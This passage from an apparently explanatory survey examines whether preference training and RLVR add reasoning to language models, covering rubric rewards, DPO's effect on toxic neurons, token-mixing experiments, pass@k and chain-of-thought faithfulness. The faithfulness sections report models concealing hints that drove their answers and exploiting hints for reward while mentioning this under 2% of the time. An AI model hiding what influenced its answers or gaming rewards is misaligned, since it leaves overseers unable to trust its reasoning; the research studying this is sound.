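### Rubrics

For open-ended tasks, developers have mostly turned to rubrics. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) gives each prompt its own list of weighted criteria and calculates the reward from those the response meets. RLVR is the special case with a single criterion, a correct final answer. The criteria can come from specialists, as in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026), or from web pages, as in QuRL, a method for open-ended questions.

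A rubric can also reward valid steps. For the school pencil problem, a developer might give 0.5 for the right answer, 0.3 for correct products and 0.2 for a last step that uses the earlier totals. A fully correct trace scores 1. The trace that reaches 4 through 82 − 78 scores 0.7, and the one that contains 7 × 12 = 82 but later uses 84 scores 0.5. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes work that uses such rubrics to penalise spurious steps in mathematical solutions that right-or-wrong rewards accept. It also reports that combining checked answers on closed problems with rubrics on open-ended questions worked better than either alone.

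A rubric's weights reflect the developer's judgement about what matters, and training on them is no better than that judgement. A rubric also rewards only what its author thought of, so it is less useful for discovering strategies that nobody has listed. A rubric that rewards concision can discourage checking, just as Gemini 2.0 Pro's choices would. The grader, usually another language model, still has to catch errors such as 7 × 12 = 82.

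The training algorithm also has to preserve the size of the differences between scores, and GRPO in its usual form doesn't fully do this. It divides each response's advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt. Suppose every group in the three-prompt example contains one response from A and one from C. On each easy prompt the rewards are 1 and 0.9, and the advantages are +1 for A and −1 for C. On the hard prompt the rewards are 0 and 0.8, and the advantages are −1 and +1. The difference of 0.8 counts no more than the difference of 0.1, so training favours A even though the scores were exact. Without the division, A's advantages would be +0.05 on each easy prompt and −0.4 on the hard one, and training would favour C. Larger groups lose less of this information.

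## What the training changes inside the model, and whether it adds reasoning

To prove their bound on what is lost by using rankings, Zhao and colleagues assume that post-training only changes which of its existing abilities a model uses for each prompt. The fourth premise of the case against preference training relies on the same assumption. If the assumption is right, even perfectly labelled preference pairs can't give a model a new way of reasoning.

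Most of the relevant experiments concern RLVR. Their results don't automatically apply to preference training, because RLVR trains a model on its own attempts, while DPO can also use text that other models wrote. The experiments below on what DPO changes inside a network concern toxic language, not mathematics.

### How far selection can go

The phrase "could already do" needs a threshold. A language model gives every token some probability, and therefore every possible text, including correct solutions to problems it will never solve in practice. If all of these counted as existing abilities, the premise would be true of any training method and would rule nothing out. Researchers therefore limit the number of attempts and measure pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of $k$ sampled attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

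The best policy under the RLHF objective shows how much selection can achieve. It multiplies the reference probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results. Suppose correct responses to a problem earn 1 and wrong ones 0, and the reference model succeeds with probability $p$. The best policy then succeeds with probability

$$\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the multiplier is about 22,000. A success rate of 1 in 100 becomes 99.5%, and 1 in 10,000 becomes 69%, but 1 in 100 million becomes only 0.02%. At 1 in 10,000, the reference model has a 2.5% chance of solving the problem in 256 attempts. Most people would say that the model couldn't solve the problem before training and could afterwards, although training only reweighted its responses.

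Training may not reach this optimum. A policy that learns from its own attempts has to produce a correct one first, and at a success rate of 1 in 10,000, only about one in 1,250 groups of eight attempts contains a success. DPO doesn't have this restriction when the preferred responses come from elsewhere, as they did for Olmo 3 Think. It can also exceed the multiplier above, because labels that always favour the correct response imply an unlimited difference in reward. The fourth premise therefore fits reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts better than DPO. In practice, though, DPO can't teach a model every ability shown in the preferred responses. Tülu got worse when Geng and colleagues trained it on pairs in which both responses were better than its own.

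### DPO and toxic language

The layers of a language model pass along a vector for each token, called the residual stream, and each layer adds something to it. Much of what a layer adds comes from its neurons. Neuron $i$ has a key vector $k_i$, which determines when it is active, and a value vector $v_i$, which it adds to the stream $x$:

$$\text{output} = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

The function $f$ is close to zero unless $x \cdot k_i$ is positive. An active neuron raises the scores of tokens whose output vectors point in a similar direction to its value vector.

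Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for such neurons in GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers of 4,096 neurons each. They trained a simple classifier, or probe, to recognise toxic comments from the model's internal vectors, then searched for value vectors that pointed the same way as the probe. Several of these promoted curses and insults. Subtracting one of them from the last layer's residual stream lowered the average toxicity score of the model's text from 0.453 to 0.305.

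The researchers then trained the model with DPO on pairs of continuations to Wikipedia sentences. GPT-2 wrote the preferred continuations normally, and wrote the rejected ones while a second program steered it towards toxic words. Training lowered the toxicity score to 0.208 but left the toxic value vectors almost unchanged. Instead, many small changes throughout the earlier layers added up to move the residual stream away from the regions where the toxic neurons become active.

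The bypass was easy to undo. When Lee and colleagues multiplied the key vectors of seven toxic neurons by 10, the toxicity score went back up to 0.458, while the model predicted ordinary Wikipedia text as well as before. They suggest that the KL penalty explains why training made many tiny changes instead of a few large ones. This remains a conjecture, since the run used only about 6,000 pairs and a short run can also leave most weights nearly unchanged.

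Lee also worked on a follow-up, which found that the bypassed neurons explain only a small part of the effect. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, took each original model, set the activity of its 256 most toxic neurons to the average level after DPO, and left everything else alone. If DPO worked mainly by quieting these neurons, this should have removed most of the toxicity. The scores come from a different toxicity classifier, so they aren't comparable with the earlier ones:

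| Model | Toxicity before | After DPO | Share of the drop from 256 toxic neurons | Toxicity after changing four larger groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium (355M) | 0.545 | 0.210 | 23.9% | 0.139 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 2.5% | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 16.5% | 0.138 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 3.1% | 0.278 |

Most of the effect came from slight changes in activity across all the neurons. After DPO, 52 to 58% of them pushed the residual stream less towards toxicity, and the rest pushed it more. The four groups in the last column contain the neurons that pushed less. They include neurons that point away from toxicity and became more active, which the first study had not considered.

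The last column is weaker evidence than it looks, because Yang and colleagues chose neurons whose contribution to toxicity had fallen and left out those whose contribution had risen. Changing only the neurons that had become less toxic would be expected to lower toxicity, so it isn't surprising that this lowered it more than DPO did in two models. The selection doesn't affect the first result, that a few toxic neurons can't account for most of the drop.

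Yang and colleagues also matched DPO without any training. They used the probe to identify which way each neuron pointed, then adjusted its activity accordingly while the model wrote. One setting reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO in all four models, although their continuations of Wikipedia sentences matched the originals somewhat less well. Evidently, all four models could already write harmless text before preference training and needed only this adjustment to do so.

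The evidence supports the fourth premise well for toxicity, but that is also where the premise was most plausible. The preferred continuations in these experiments were text that GPT-2 would have written anyway, so the preference pairs gave it nothing new to learn.

Safety training may be a special case for another reason. Yang and colleagues describe a 2024 finding by Qi and colleagues that aligned models differ from their base models mainly in the first few tokens of a response. Changing those tokens is often enough to produce a refusal, because a response that opens with "I can't help with that" will probably continue as one. But the opening of a solution to a mathematics problem can't determine whether a later multiplication is right.

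Benchmark gains after DPO don't show whether it adds reasoning. The large gains that Pang and colleagues got on GSM8K, for example, could have come from making the model more likely to write correct solutions that it already wrote some of the time. Finding out whether DPO added anything new would require testing the model before and after training with many attempts per problem, as researchers have done for RLVR.

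### Borrowing 4% of the tokens

The most direct test of what RLVR contributes mixes a trained model with its untrained original. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems using GRPO, without prior SFT. Its accuracy on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025 rose from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then tried to get the same gain from the base model by changing only how it generates text.

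One possible explanation of RLVR's gains is that it just makes the base model's most likely solutions even more likely. Power sampling does this without training. It draws whole responses in proportion to the fourth power of their probability, so a response twice as likely as another becomes sixteen times as likely. On MATH-500, this recovered between 18% and 27% of RLVR's gain for three pairs of models. On AIME, it brought no consistent gain, and more responses ended in repetition or without an answer. The test is imperfect because it limited responses to 8,192 tokens and the sampler handles long responses poorly. The result is still plausible, because the base model's most likely solutions to hard problems are mostly wrong, and making them more likely doesn't help. RLVR selects by correctness, which requires information that the base model's probabilities don't contain.

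In the main experiment, the program compared the base and trained models' most likely next tokens for the same partial solution. If the tokens matched, it sampled the next token from the base model as usual; otherwise, it used the trained model's token. The tokens differed at about 4% of positions. Accuracy rose to 18.4%, an increase equal to 90.5% of the gain from training (95% interval, 77% to 109%).

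The two models agree on the best token at 96% of positions, so the mixture behaves much like the trained model throughout. The high recovery is therefore less surprising than the small number of disagreements. A typical response in the mixture was about 6,200 tokens long, so the remaining 4% still amounts to roughly 250 tokens taken from the trained model. The program also needed the trained model at every position to determine where to use them.

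Zhang and colleagues noticed that every response in the mixture began with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word. They measured how much this word contributes by itself:

| How the base model generated its response | Accuracy on AIME |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 10.0 |
| "Alright" as the first word | 13.2 |
| "Alright", then its own most likely token at each disagreement | 14.7 |
| "Alright", then the trained model's token at each disagreement | 18.4 |
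| For comparison: the trained model alone | 19.3 |

Forcing the base model to open with the single word "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain. The word has no mathematical content, so this part of the gain must have been available in the base model. "Alright" probably resembles the start of worked solutions the model saw in pretraining, so the model continues in the same manner. The exact share is uncertain, because forcing the longer opening "Alright, I" gave only 11.6%, and repeated tests of the unchanged base model ranged from about 8.2% to 10.3%.

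The opening added 3.2 points, and the trained model's later tokens added another 5.2. When the base model used its own most likely token at those later positions instead, it got less than a third of the 5.2-point gain.

### Why a few tokens can redirect a solution

Each token borrowed from the trained model becomes part of the text that the base model continues. In one of the mixture's solutions, just after 404 and 405 were added to get 809, the trained model supplied the word "Wait", and the solution continued with a check for double counting. The base model generated nearly all the words in such checks, but it might not have started one without the borrowed token. The mixture's responses were also almost twice as long as the base model's, at about 6,200 tokens compared with 3,200.

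Small improvements at each step also compound over a long solution. Suppose a problem requires ten decisions, all of which must be right. A model that gets each one right 80% of the time solves the problem in 11% of attempts. At 86% per decision, it succeeds in 22% of attempts, twice as often, although its choices have changed only slightly.

Words such as "Wait" do not explain the improvement by themselves, although the trained model used them 5.7 times per response and the base model only 0.3 times. Zhang and colleagues tested this by inserting them according to fixed rules. One rule forced "Wait" whenever the base model was about to write a section heading after a formula, and accuracy fell from 10.0% to 4.5%. Another inserted it whenever it was among the model's five most likely next tokens, and all 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong.

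This matters for meaning (a), the organisation of the trace. Preferring traces with more checks might only teach a model to write "Wait" more often, and on this evidence, more checks in the wrong places would make the model worse. Preference pairs would have to show when a check is useful, for example by pairing attempts in which a check caught an error with attempts that lacked the check.

The experiment doesn't identify which borrowed tokens mattered. In 38 successful responses to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording. Only 2.6% were openings or reflective words, and 2.2% were numbers. It may be that a few of the changes decided the outcome and most of the rewording had no effect.

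Mukherjee and colleagues reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning also changes only a small part of a model's weights. Neither kind of sparsity is strong evidence about whether a model has gained an ability, because a small change can have a large effect, just as correcting one line of a computer program can make it succeed on every input where it used to fail.

### Formatting and arithmetic inside a small model

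Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, studied the model's internal vectors instead of its tokens. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a long list. Their list had 12,288 features, with 32 in use at a time. Researchers can often tell what a feature represents from the text in which it is active. Autoencoders trained separately learn different features, so Du and colleagues trained a single one on vectors from the original model and all its later versions, which let them follow the same features through training.

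They mainly studied Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct over 600 steps of GRPO on mathematics problems. The changes were small and gradual, and the largest ones involved about ten features near the end of the network. The largest shift in layer 27 of 28 was more than four times the largest shift in layer 6. Training strengthened features for paragraph breaks, new steps, mathematical formatting and arithmetic operators, and weakened features for the people, objects and units in the problem. About 86% of the total strengthening came in the first 50 steps.

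The method would miss many changes in reasoning, though. The researchers measured these shifts at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any of its solution, and the autoencoder left more than half of the variation in the vectors unexplained. So there could be larger shifts that they didn't detect.

The reward required the answer to appear inside a special marker, such as a pair of answer tags. Du and colleagues therefore scored each response in two ways. Strict accuracy requires a correct answer in the marker, while lenient accuracy accepts a correct answer in any form. They then steered the original model, without training it, by adding the directions of the strengthened features to its vectors:

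| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Responses with the marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Original with steering | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After RLVR | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Steering reproduced the main effect of this short training run, which was to make the model put its answers in the marker. Nearly all of the increase in strict accuracy came from this. The differences in lenient accuracy are well within the margin of error, so there was hardly any improvement in reasoning for steering to reproduce, and the experiment can't show that such improvements come from existing features. Du and colleagues also state that steering recovered about 80% of the gain from reinforcement learning, but the figure in the table is 114% for strict accuracy, and it isn't clear how they arrived at 80%.

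A longer run did improve the answers themselves. After another 2,000 steps, lenient accuracy was 40.8%, versus 30.0% for the original model on the same test. If the test had about 120 problems, as the confidence intervals in the steering experiment imply, the model solved about 13 more. The gain is modest and somewhat uncertain, but a change of format can't explain it, because lenient accuracy ignores format.

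Du and colleagues also found a set of features that the trained model needs for arithmetic. Removing them lowered lenient accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%, and the model began to corrupt numbers partway through solutions that still looked orderly. Removing a set of formatting features changed accuracy by less than a point. Yet strengthening the arithmetic features in the original model recovered only 6 of the about 34 points gained through RLVR. The trained model kept these features active throughout a solution, while in the original model they faded. Training seems to have added the ability here to sustain a computation whose parts already existed.

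These causal tests worked for the 1.5-billion-parameter model but were inconclusive for the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models. In the larger models, formatting features were also among those that training strengthened most.

Du and colleagues gave an untrained model a few worked examples in its prompt, which raised its score on GSM8K from 39.6% to 74.8%. The trained model scored 76.0% without examples. On the harder MATH-500, examples raised the untrained model's score from 36.0% to 45.2%, while training raised it to 61.4%. Examples alone therefore gave 97% of the gain from training on GSM8K, but 36% on MATH-500. Less of the gain seems to come from telling the model what kind of answer to write when the problems are harder.

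### The dispute over new ability

Training can make a behaviour much more common without having created it. The best-known evidence for new ability comes from DeepSeek-R1, which checked its work and backtracked more often in its traces as it trained on outcome rewards. Many people took this as a sign that reinforcement learning had taught it to reflect, but Zhang and colleagues point to studies that found both behaviours in base models. In their own experiment, the base model already wrote "Wait" in some responses, and training made the word about twenty times as common.

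Yue and colleagues proposed a different test in 2025. If training only makes solutions the base model can already produce more likely, the base model should catch up when both get enough attempts. They found that it often does, and sometimes overtakes the trained model. They concluded that current RLVR mostly helps models find solutions the base model could already produce.

Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern, with one interesting exception. These are the percentages of the 120 AIME problems solved:

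| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 10.3 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, after RLVR | 19.8 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 61.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, token mixture | 19.0 | 41.7 | 54.7 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 19.8 | 38.6 | 50.2 | 68.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, after RLVR | 28.3 | 50.1 | 57.4 | 66.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, token mixture | 27.2 | 51.7 | 58.3 | 72.5 |

After 256 attempts, the trained 4-billion-parameter model had no advantage over its base model. One likely reason is that its attempts had become too similar. Sixteen responses from the base model had 15.6 different openings on average, while sixteen from the trained model had 3.2.

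The token mixture solved more problems than the trained model. It used the trained model's choices but kept much of the base model's variety, with 9.7 different openings. Having two models doesn't fully explain the gain, since pass@256 was only 61.5% when the researchers used the trained model for 92% of whole responses and the base model for the rest. The mixture's lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model falls just short of significance. Each attempt also takes more compute because both models have to run at every token.

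The trained model's low pass@256 doesn't show that its token choices add nothing useful to the base model's. The base model may not even have been able to produce some of the borrowed tokens, because its sampler discarded the least likely tokens at each position, up to a total of 5% of the probability.

Results on easier problems fit Yue and colleagues' account better. Du and colleagues took 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model got wrong before training but solved afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the untrained model solved all 29, and on average 23.5% of its attempts succeeded.

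Pass@k is less informative at large $k$ because a model can reach the right answer by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. If a model's guesses were spread evenly over them, 256 attempts would include the right answer at least once 23% of the time, without any valid reasoning. A base model that gives more varied answers benefits more from guessing. In 2025, Xumeng Wen and colleagues addressed this with measures that assess the reasoning in each attempt as well as the answer, and concluded that RLVR does encourage correct reasoning. Correct reasoning in this sense is close to meaning (b), whether the steps are valid. Pass@k would not detect a gain in validity, because it checks only the final answer.

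ProRL, also from 2025, argues for longer training. It reports that prolonged, carefully controlled reinforcement learning can produce models that solve problems the base model cannot. Du and colleagues found their improvement only after 2,000 extra steps, which gives some support to the idea that short runs are a poor guide to what longer training can do.

### A curriculum at the edge of what a model can solve

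*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) traces the limit to hard problems on which every attempt in a group fails, because GRPO learns nothing from such a group. If a model solves a problem once in every 1,000 attempts, more than 99% of groups of eight attempts will contain no correct answer.

Researchers trained five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in three rounds. In each round, the model first made up to 256 attempts at each problem, to identify the problems it could barely solve or couldn't solve at all. The researchers chose 20 problems near this boundary, obtained worked solutions from a teacher, and briefly trained the model on them with SFT. They then continued GRPO training on problems of suitable difficulty. Across AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500, this method raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points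 over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5.

The average change for ordinary RLVR is small, but individual models changed a lot in both directions. Ordinary RLVR raised the average pass@256 of Qwen3-8B from 42.4% to 56.6% and lowered that of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 49.0% to 34.0%. The gain for Qwen3-8B would be hard to explain if RLVR could never help a model solve more problems.

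The baseline may be misleading, though. Cai and colleagues' untrained Qwen3-8B solved 23% of the AIME 2024 problems and 12% of the AIME 2025 problems in 256 attempts, while Zhang and colleagues' base version of Qwen3-8B solved 68% of AIME problems in the same number of attempts. Something in Cai and colleagues' test, such as a length limit or the required answer format, probably hid what the untrained model could do. Part of the apparent growth in ability may therefore be better formatting, as in the short run that Du and colleagues studied.

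The curriculum also doesn't test reinforcement learning alone, because the teacher's solutions brought in text the model might never have written. But it suggests that a few examples can get training past the point where every attempt fails. Preference pairs whose preferred responses come from a stronger model could do the same, but Cai and colleagues didn't try this.

### When selecting tokens adds solutions

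Whether training selects from what the base model can already do or adds something new depends partly on whether one counts tokens or complete solutions. Suppose again that a problem requires ten decisions, and that the base model gets each one right only 10% of the time. It would produce a correct solution once in ten billion attempts. If training raises each decision to 90%, the model succeeds in 35% of attempts. Training has then added a solution that was practically out of reach, and it has done so by selecting tokens that the base model could easily have written at each step.

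Training on this problem alone would never teach the model to solve it, because no attempt would succeed. But other problems may need only two of the ten decisions, and the base model solves those once in a hundred attempts. Reinforcement learning can improve those two decisions, and since the model uses the same weights for every problem, the improvement may carry over. After training on enough such problems, the model could start to solve the ten-decision one. This is one way that longer training or a good curriculum could go beyond the base model while rewarding only what the model itself writes. It depends on the skills transferring and on the model's attempts staying varied enough during training.

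A strong KL penalty would limit this. Even with the multiplier of about 22,000 for $\beta = 0.1$, a solution that started with a one-in-ten-billion chance would appear less than once in 450,000 attempts. This limit doesn't apply to RLVR runs without the penalty.

Even without complete solutions, a model can also be trained on preferences between steps, if a judge can recognise a good step directly. If the model gets a decision right 10% of the time, 32 samples of that step will include a correct version about 97% of the time, which is enough to build a preference pair for each of the ten decisions.

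## Whether training the written steps trains the computation behind them

The fifth premise of the case against preference training is that the written steps are not the computation that produces the answer. They can differ from it in more than one way, and only some of these differences would stop training on the steps from changing the reasoning.

### Validity, usefulness and faithfulness

A trace is valid if each step is true and follows from the problem and the earlier steps. It is useful if removing it would make the model's answers worse. It is faithful if it reports what in fact determined the answer. Suppose the school pencil problem comes with a note in the margin that gives the answer as 4. Each of these traces has only one of the three properties:

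| Trace | What happens in the network | Property |
|---|---|---|
| "7 × 12 = 84, 16 × 5 = 80, 84 − 80 = 4" | It copies 4 from the note, and would do so without a trace | Valid |
| "7 × 12 = 82, 16 × 5 = 78, so 4 are left" | It makes no use of the note and needs the trace, but "82" works as a code for 84 and "78" as a code for 80 | Useful |
| "The note gives 4, and notes are never wrong, so 4" | It copies 4 from the note, and would do so without a trace | Faithful |

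The rival view, that changing a model's tokens changes its reasoning, requires only that the written steps be useful, even if they are not faithful. In the second row, training that changed the written numbers would also change the answer, although a reader would misunderstand why. Faithfulness matters to people who supervise a model by reading its traces. It also matters to people who label steps, because they judge what the words mean to a reader, which may differ from what the words do in the network.

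### Planted hints

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested faithfulness in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) describes their design and repeats it on other models. A model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with a hint that points to a particular option. The hint may be an expert's opinion, a claim that the model chose this option before, a pattern in the order of the options, an answer key in the metadata, a detail of the grading system, or information supposedly obtained without permission. If the model switches to the hinted option, the hint presumably influenced it, and a faithful trace should mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%.

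Reinforcement learning on outcomes only modestly raised how often models' traces mentioned the hints they used, before the rate levelled off. When training taught models to exploit hints to earn reward, their traces mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. This is to be expected, because the reward is the same whether or not the trace mentions the hint.

Young's test covered 12 open models and 10,276 cases in which a hint changed the answer. The share of these cases in which the model disclosed the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, nearly double the earlier figure, and Young suggests that more explicit hints, a looser criterion and updates to the model may explain the difference. The rates depend heavily on the judge. For hints that cite an expert, Claude Sonnet 4 found disclosure in 53.9% of cases, while keywords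 combined with a panel of other models found it in 97.3%, so comparing models under one judge is more informative than any single rate. The two Olmo models, whose training recipe includes DPO on whole traces, scored 81.0% and 56.9%, so the recipe alone doesn't determine how much a model discloses.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The objection has some force, because a model might actually compute 84 and 80 and also give some weight to the note. The trace would then leave out one cause, but the steps it contains would still have contributed to the answer. The hint test shows that something outside the written steps affected the answer, but it can't show that the steps had no effect.

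*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also finds unfaithful traces on standard benchmarks, without planted hints. One sign of unfaithfulness is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions but argues for it differently each time. Models trained to write long traces were generally more faithful, but not entirely so.

### Traces that mean nothing

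If a trace helps because of what its steps mean, training on meaningless steps should remove the benefit. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Semantics* on 30-by-30-cell mazes. They trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch, each on 500,000 mazes, with a search log and a correct path for each maze. The logs came from A*, an algorithm that explores cells in order of their distance from the start plus an estimate of the distance to the goal. A program can replay such a log and check every entry, so validity has an exact meaning for these logs, which it lacks for reasoning written in prose.

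The researchers then shuffled the logs, so that each maze kept its own correct path but came with another maze's log. On new mazes of the kind used in training, the model trained on matching logs found a correct path 79.9% of the time, the model trained on shuffled logs 83.3%, and a model trained on paths alone 10.0%. On a second kind of maze, with loops and open caves, the model trained on matching logs found a correct path 56.2% of the time and the model trained on shuffled logs 89.1%. The models trained on shuffled logs never wrote a valid log.

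A trace doesn't have to be valid to come with a large gain in accuracy. It is less clear that the trace helps while the model is solving a maze, because the model trained on paths alone saw far less text per maze, and some of the gain may come from the extra training. Separating the effect of the trace from that of the extra training would require removing the trace from a model that has already been trained.

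*State over Tokens* (2025) offers an interpretation that fits the result. The network starts afresh at each token, so the text must carry whatever the computation needs from one token to the next. The tokens can carry this information whatever they mean as English, as "82" does in the second row of the table. On this account, the maze experiment is a reason not to read traces literally, but it isn't evidence against the claim that writing them is part of the computation.

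The result also doesn't hold everywhere. Li and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-32B got worse when trained on mathematics traces whose steps came from other problems. Pretraining alone can't explain the difference, because Valmeekam and colleagues report largely consistent results when they fine-tuned the pretrained Qwen3 8B on mazes. Perhaps the mathematics model already wrote useful steps and the irrelevant ones displaced them, whereas the maze model had few useful steps to lose.

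### Whether rewarding answers makes the steps valid

Valmeekam and colleagues also continued training with GRPO, rewarding correct paths and ignoring the logs. These are the percentages for the two models that had learned from matching logs, each tested on the kind of maze it was trained on. The last column is the product of the other two:

| Mazes | Correct path | Valid log, among correct paths | Both |
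|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops, before GRPO | 79.9 | 97.1 | 78 |
| Without loops, after GRPO | 89.6 | 98.2 | 88 |
| With loops, before GRPO | 56.2 | 81.1 | 46 |
| With loops, after GRPO | 89.1 | 43.4 | 39 |

On the mazes with loops, accuracy rose by 33 points while log validity fell by half. Newly solved mazes with invalid logs can't explain the whole drop, because the share of mazes with both a correct path and a valid log also fell. The reward didn't depend on whether the logs were valid, yet they stayed valid on the other kind of maze, so rewarding answers doesn't consistently raise or lower validity.

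In ordinary mathematics, researchers have to rely on looser measures. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) used language models to classify errors in the steps of GSM8K solutions. RLVR made the steps more consistent with one another, especially on problems the model solved only after training. The paper warns that locally consistent steps can still form an invalid solution.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured usefulness instead. They cut a trace of $T$ tokens off after each token $k$, forced the model to answer there, and recorded the probability $p_k$ of its original answer. Their score is the average distance between these probabilities and the one after the full trace:

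$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal. A score near zero means the answer was settled before the model wrote its first step. A second score measures whether another model, GPT-4o-mini, reaches the same answer from the trace alone as from the trace and the question together.

After RLVR on 40 puzzle and algorithm tasks, the first score fell on 19 tasks and the second on 17. This shows that accuracy can rise without the answer coming to depend more on the trace. It isn't evidence of a general decline, because about half the tasks would show a fall if training had no systematic effect. Both scores rose reliably only where accuracy rose by more than 50 points.

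The researchers then trained separate models to answer directly, with no trace. On tasks where both scores had ended low, these models were about 5 points more accurate than those trained to reason. On tasks where at least one score was high, they were 18 points less accurate. Whether the fifth premise is true therefore depends on the task. The steps matter a great deal when a small model can't learn to answer directly, but may do nothing when it can.

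### Making the answer depend on the steps

Evidence about RLHF itself is older and less consistent. In *Making Reasoning Matter*, Paul, West and colleagues (2024) gave models a problem and steps that GPT-4 had written for it, then replaced those steps with ones for an altered version of the problem. The drop in accuracy, which they call the indirect effect, measures how much the answer depends on the steps. On GSM8K, it was 27.5 points for the base model Llama-2-7B and 1.4 points for the chat version, which was trained with RLHF.

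Paul and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may discourage faithful reasoning, but their other results don't support this well. ChatGPT and Stable Vicuna, which also had RLHF, showed effects of 57.8 and 45.1 points on the same problems. The two Llama models also differ in ways other than RLHF. And a small effect isn't always a fault. GPT-4 often treated the swapped steps in mathematics problems as mistakes and wrote correct ones, which is the right response to a step like "7 × 12 = 82".

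To make answers depend more on the steps, the same researchers built FRODO, which uses two small models. The first writes the steps and is trained with DPO on pairs in which the preferred steps are correct and the rejected ones are irrelevant or lead to another answer. The second reads the question and the steps, then answers. It learns to give the right answer after correct steps and the matching wrong answer after altered steps. A ranking loss also makes the right answer score higher after the correct steps than after the altered ones, so a model that answered from the question alone would do badly on both objectives.

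With the 770-million-parameter T5-large, FRODO was about 5 points more accurate than SFT on each of four question-answering tests, and DPO accounted for 1 to 2 of those points. With a larger T5 model, the indirect effect rose from 32.2 to 39.9 on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, and from 29.2 to 31.2 on QuaRel, which asks about everyday physical relationships. DPO can't have caused the increase in indirect effect, because it trained only the model that writes the steps, and the test used steps written by GPT-4. Preferences between traces improved the steps here, but training the second model to use them required a loss on the answers.

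SFT before RLVR can also make the answer depend more on the trace. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues tested this on eight tasks where RLVR alone had left the answer almost independent of the trace. They first trained the model on 64 worked traces from OpenAI's o3-mini, with the answers removed. After RLVR, the CIR score was about 0.4, compared with 0.05 without the worked traces, and accuracy was also higher. Adding the CIR score to the reward raised the score without any worked traces and left accuracy about the same.

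Cutting a trace short also removes information, so a reward based on truncation may favour traces for the wrong reason. *CRoS* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shuffles the steps instead. Its score is the log-probability of the original answer after the original trace, minus the average log-probability of that same answer after shuffled copies of the trace. Training ranks the correct responses in each group by this score and rewards those near the top.

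The 4-billion-parameter Gemma model trained this way solved 46.8% of 500 puzzles of kinds it hadn't trained on, compared with 41.8% after training on outcomes alone. It mentioned hints that influenced its answer in 34.0% of cases, while none of the alternatives exceeded 20.2%. When answers counted only if another model also judged the reasoning correct, the Gemma model averaged 43.4% over different numbers of attempts, against 41.4% for the comparison. The gains in accuracy and judged reasoning are small for a test of this size. The training score also comes from a frozen copy of the original model, so it measures how much that copy's answer depends on the order of the steps. The trained model could in principle learn to write steps that score well and still reach its answer in some other way.

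*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) intervenes in the training updates. Its arithmetic problems come with hints that are right 75% of the time, so a model can score about 75% by following them without doing any arithmetic. The interventions made answers depend more on the trace and less directly on the prompt than plain reinforcement learning did.

### Making the steps report what influenced the answer

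Another approach is to leave the computation as it is and train the trace to describe it. Hase and Potts (2026) do this in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. They add a cue to a question, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and run the model with and without it. A second language model reads the cued question, the trace and the answer, and predicts what the first model would answer without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the trace has left something out. The first model then has up to ten attempts to rewrite its trace to state the cue's influence, stopping when the prediction is correct.

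Training makes the faithful trace $r^+$ more likely and the unfaithful one $r^-$ less likely, each together with its answer $y$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -R\,\log p(r^+, y^+ \mid x) \;-\; 0.4\,R\,\log\big(1 - p(r^-, y^- \mid x)\big)$$

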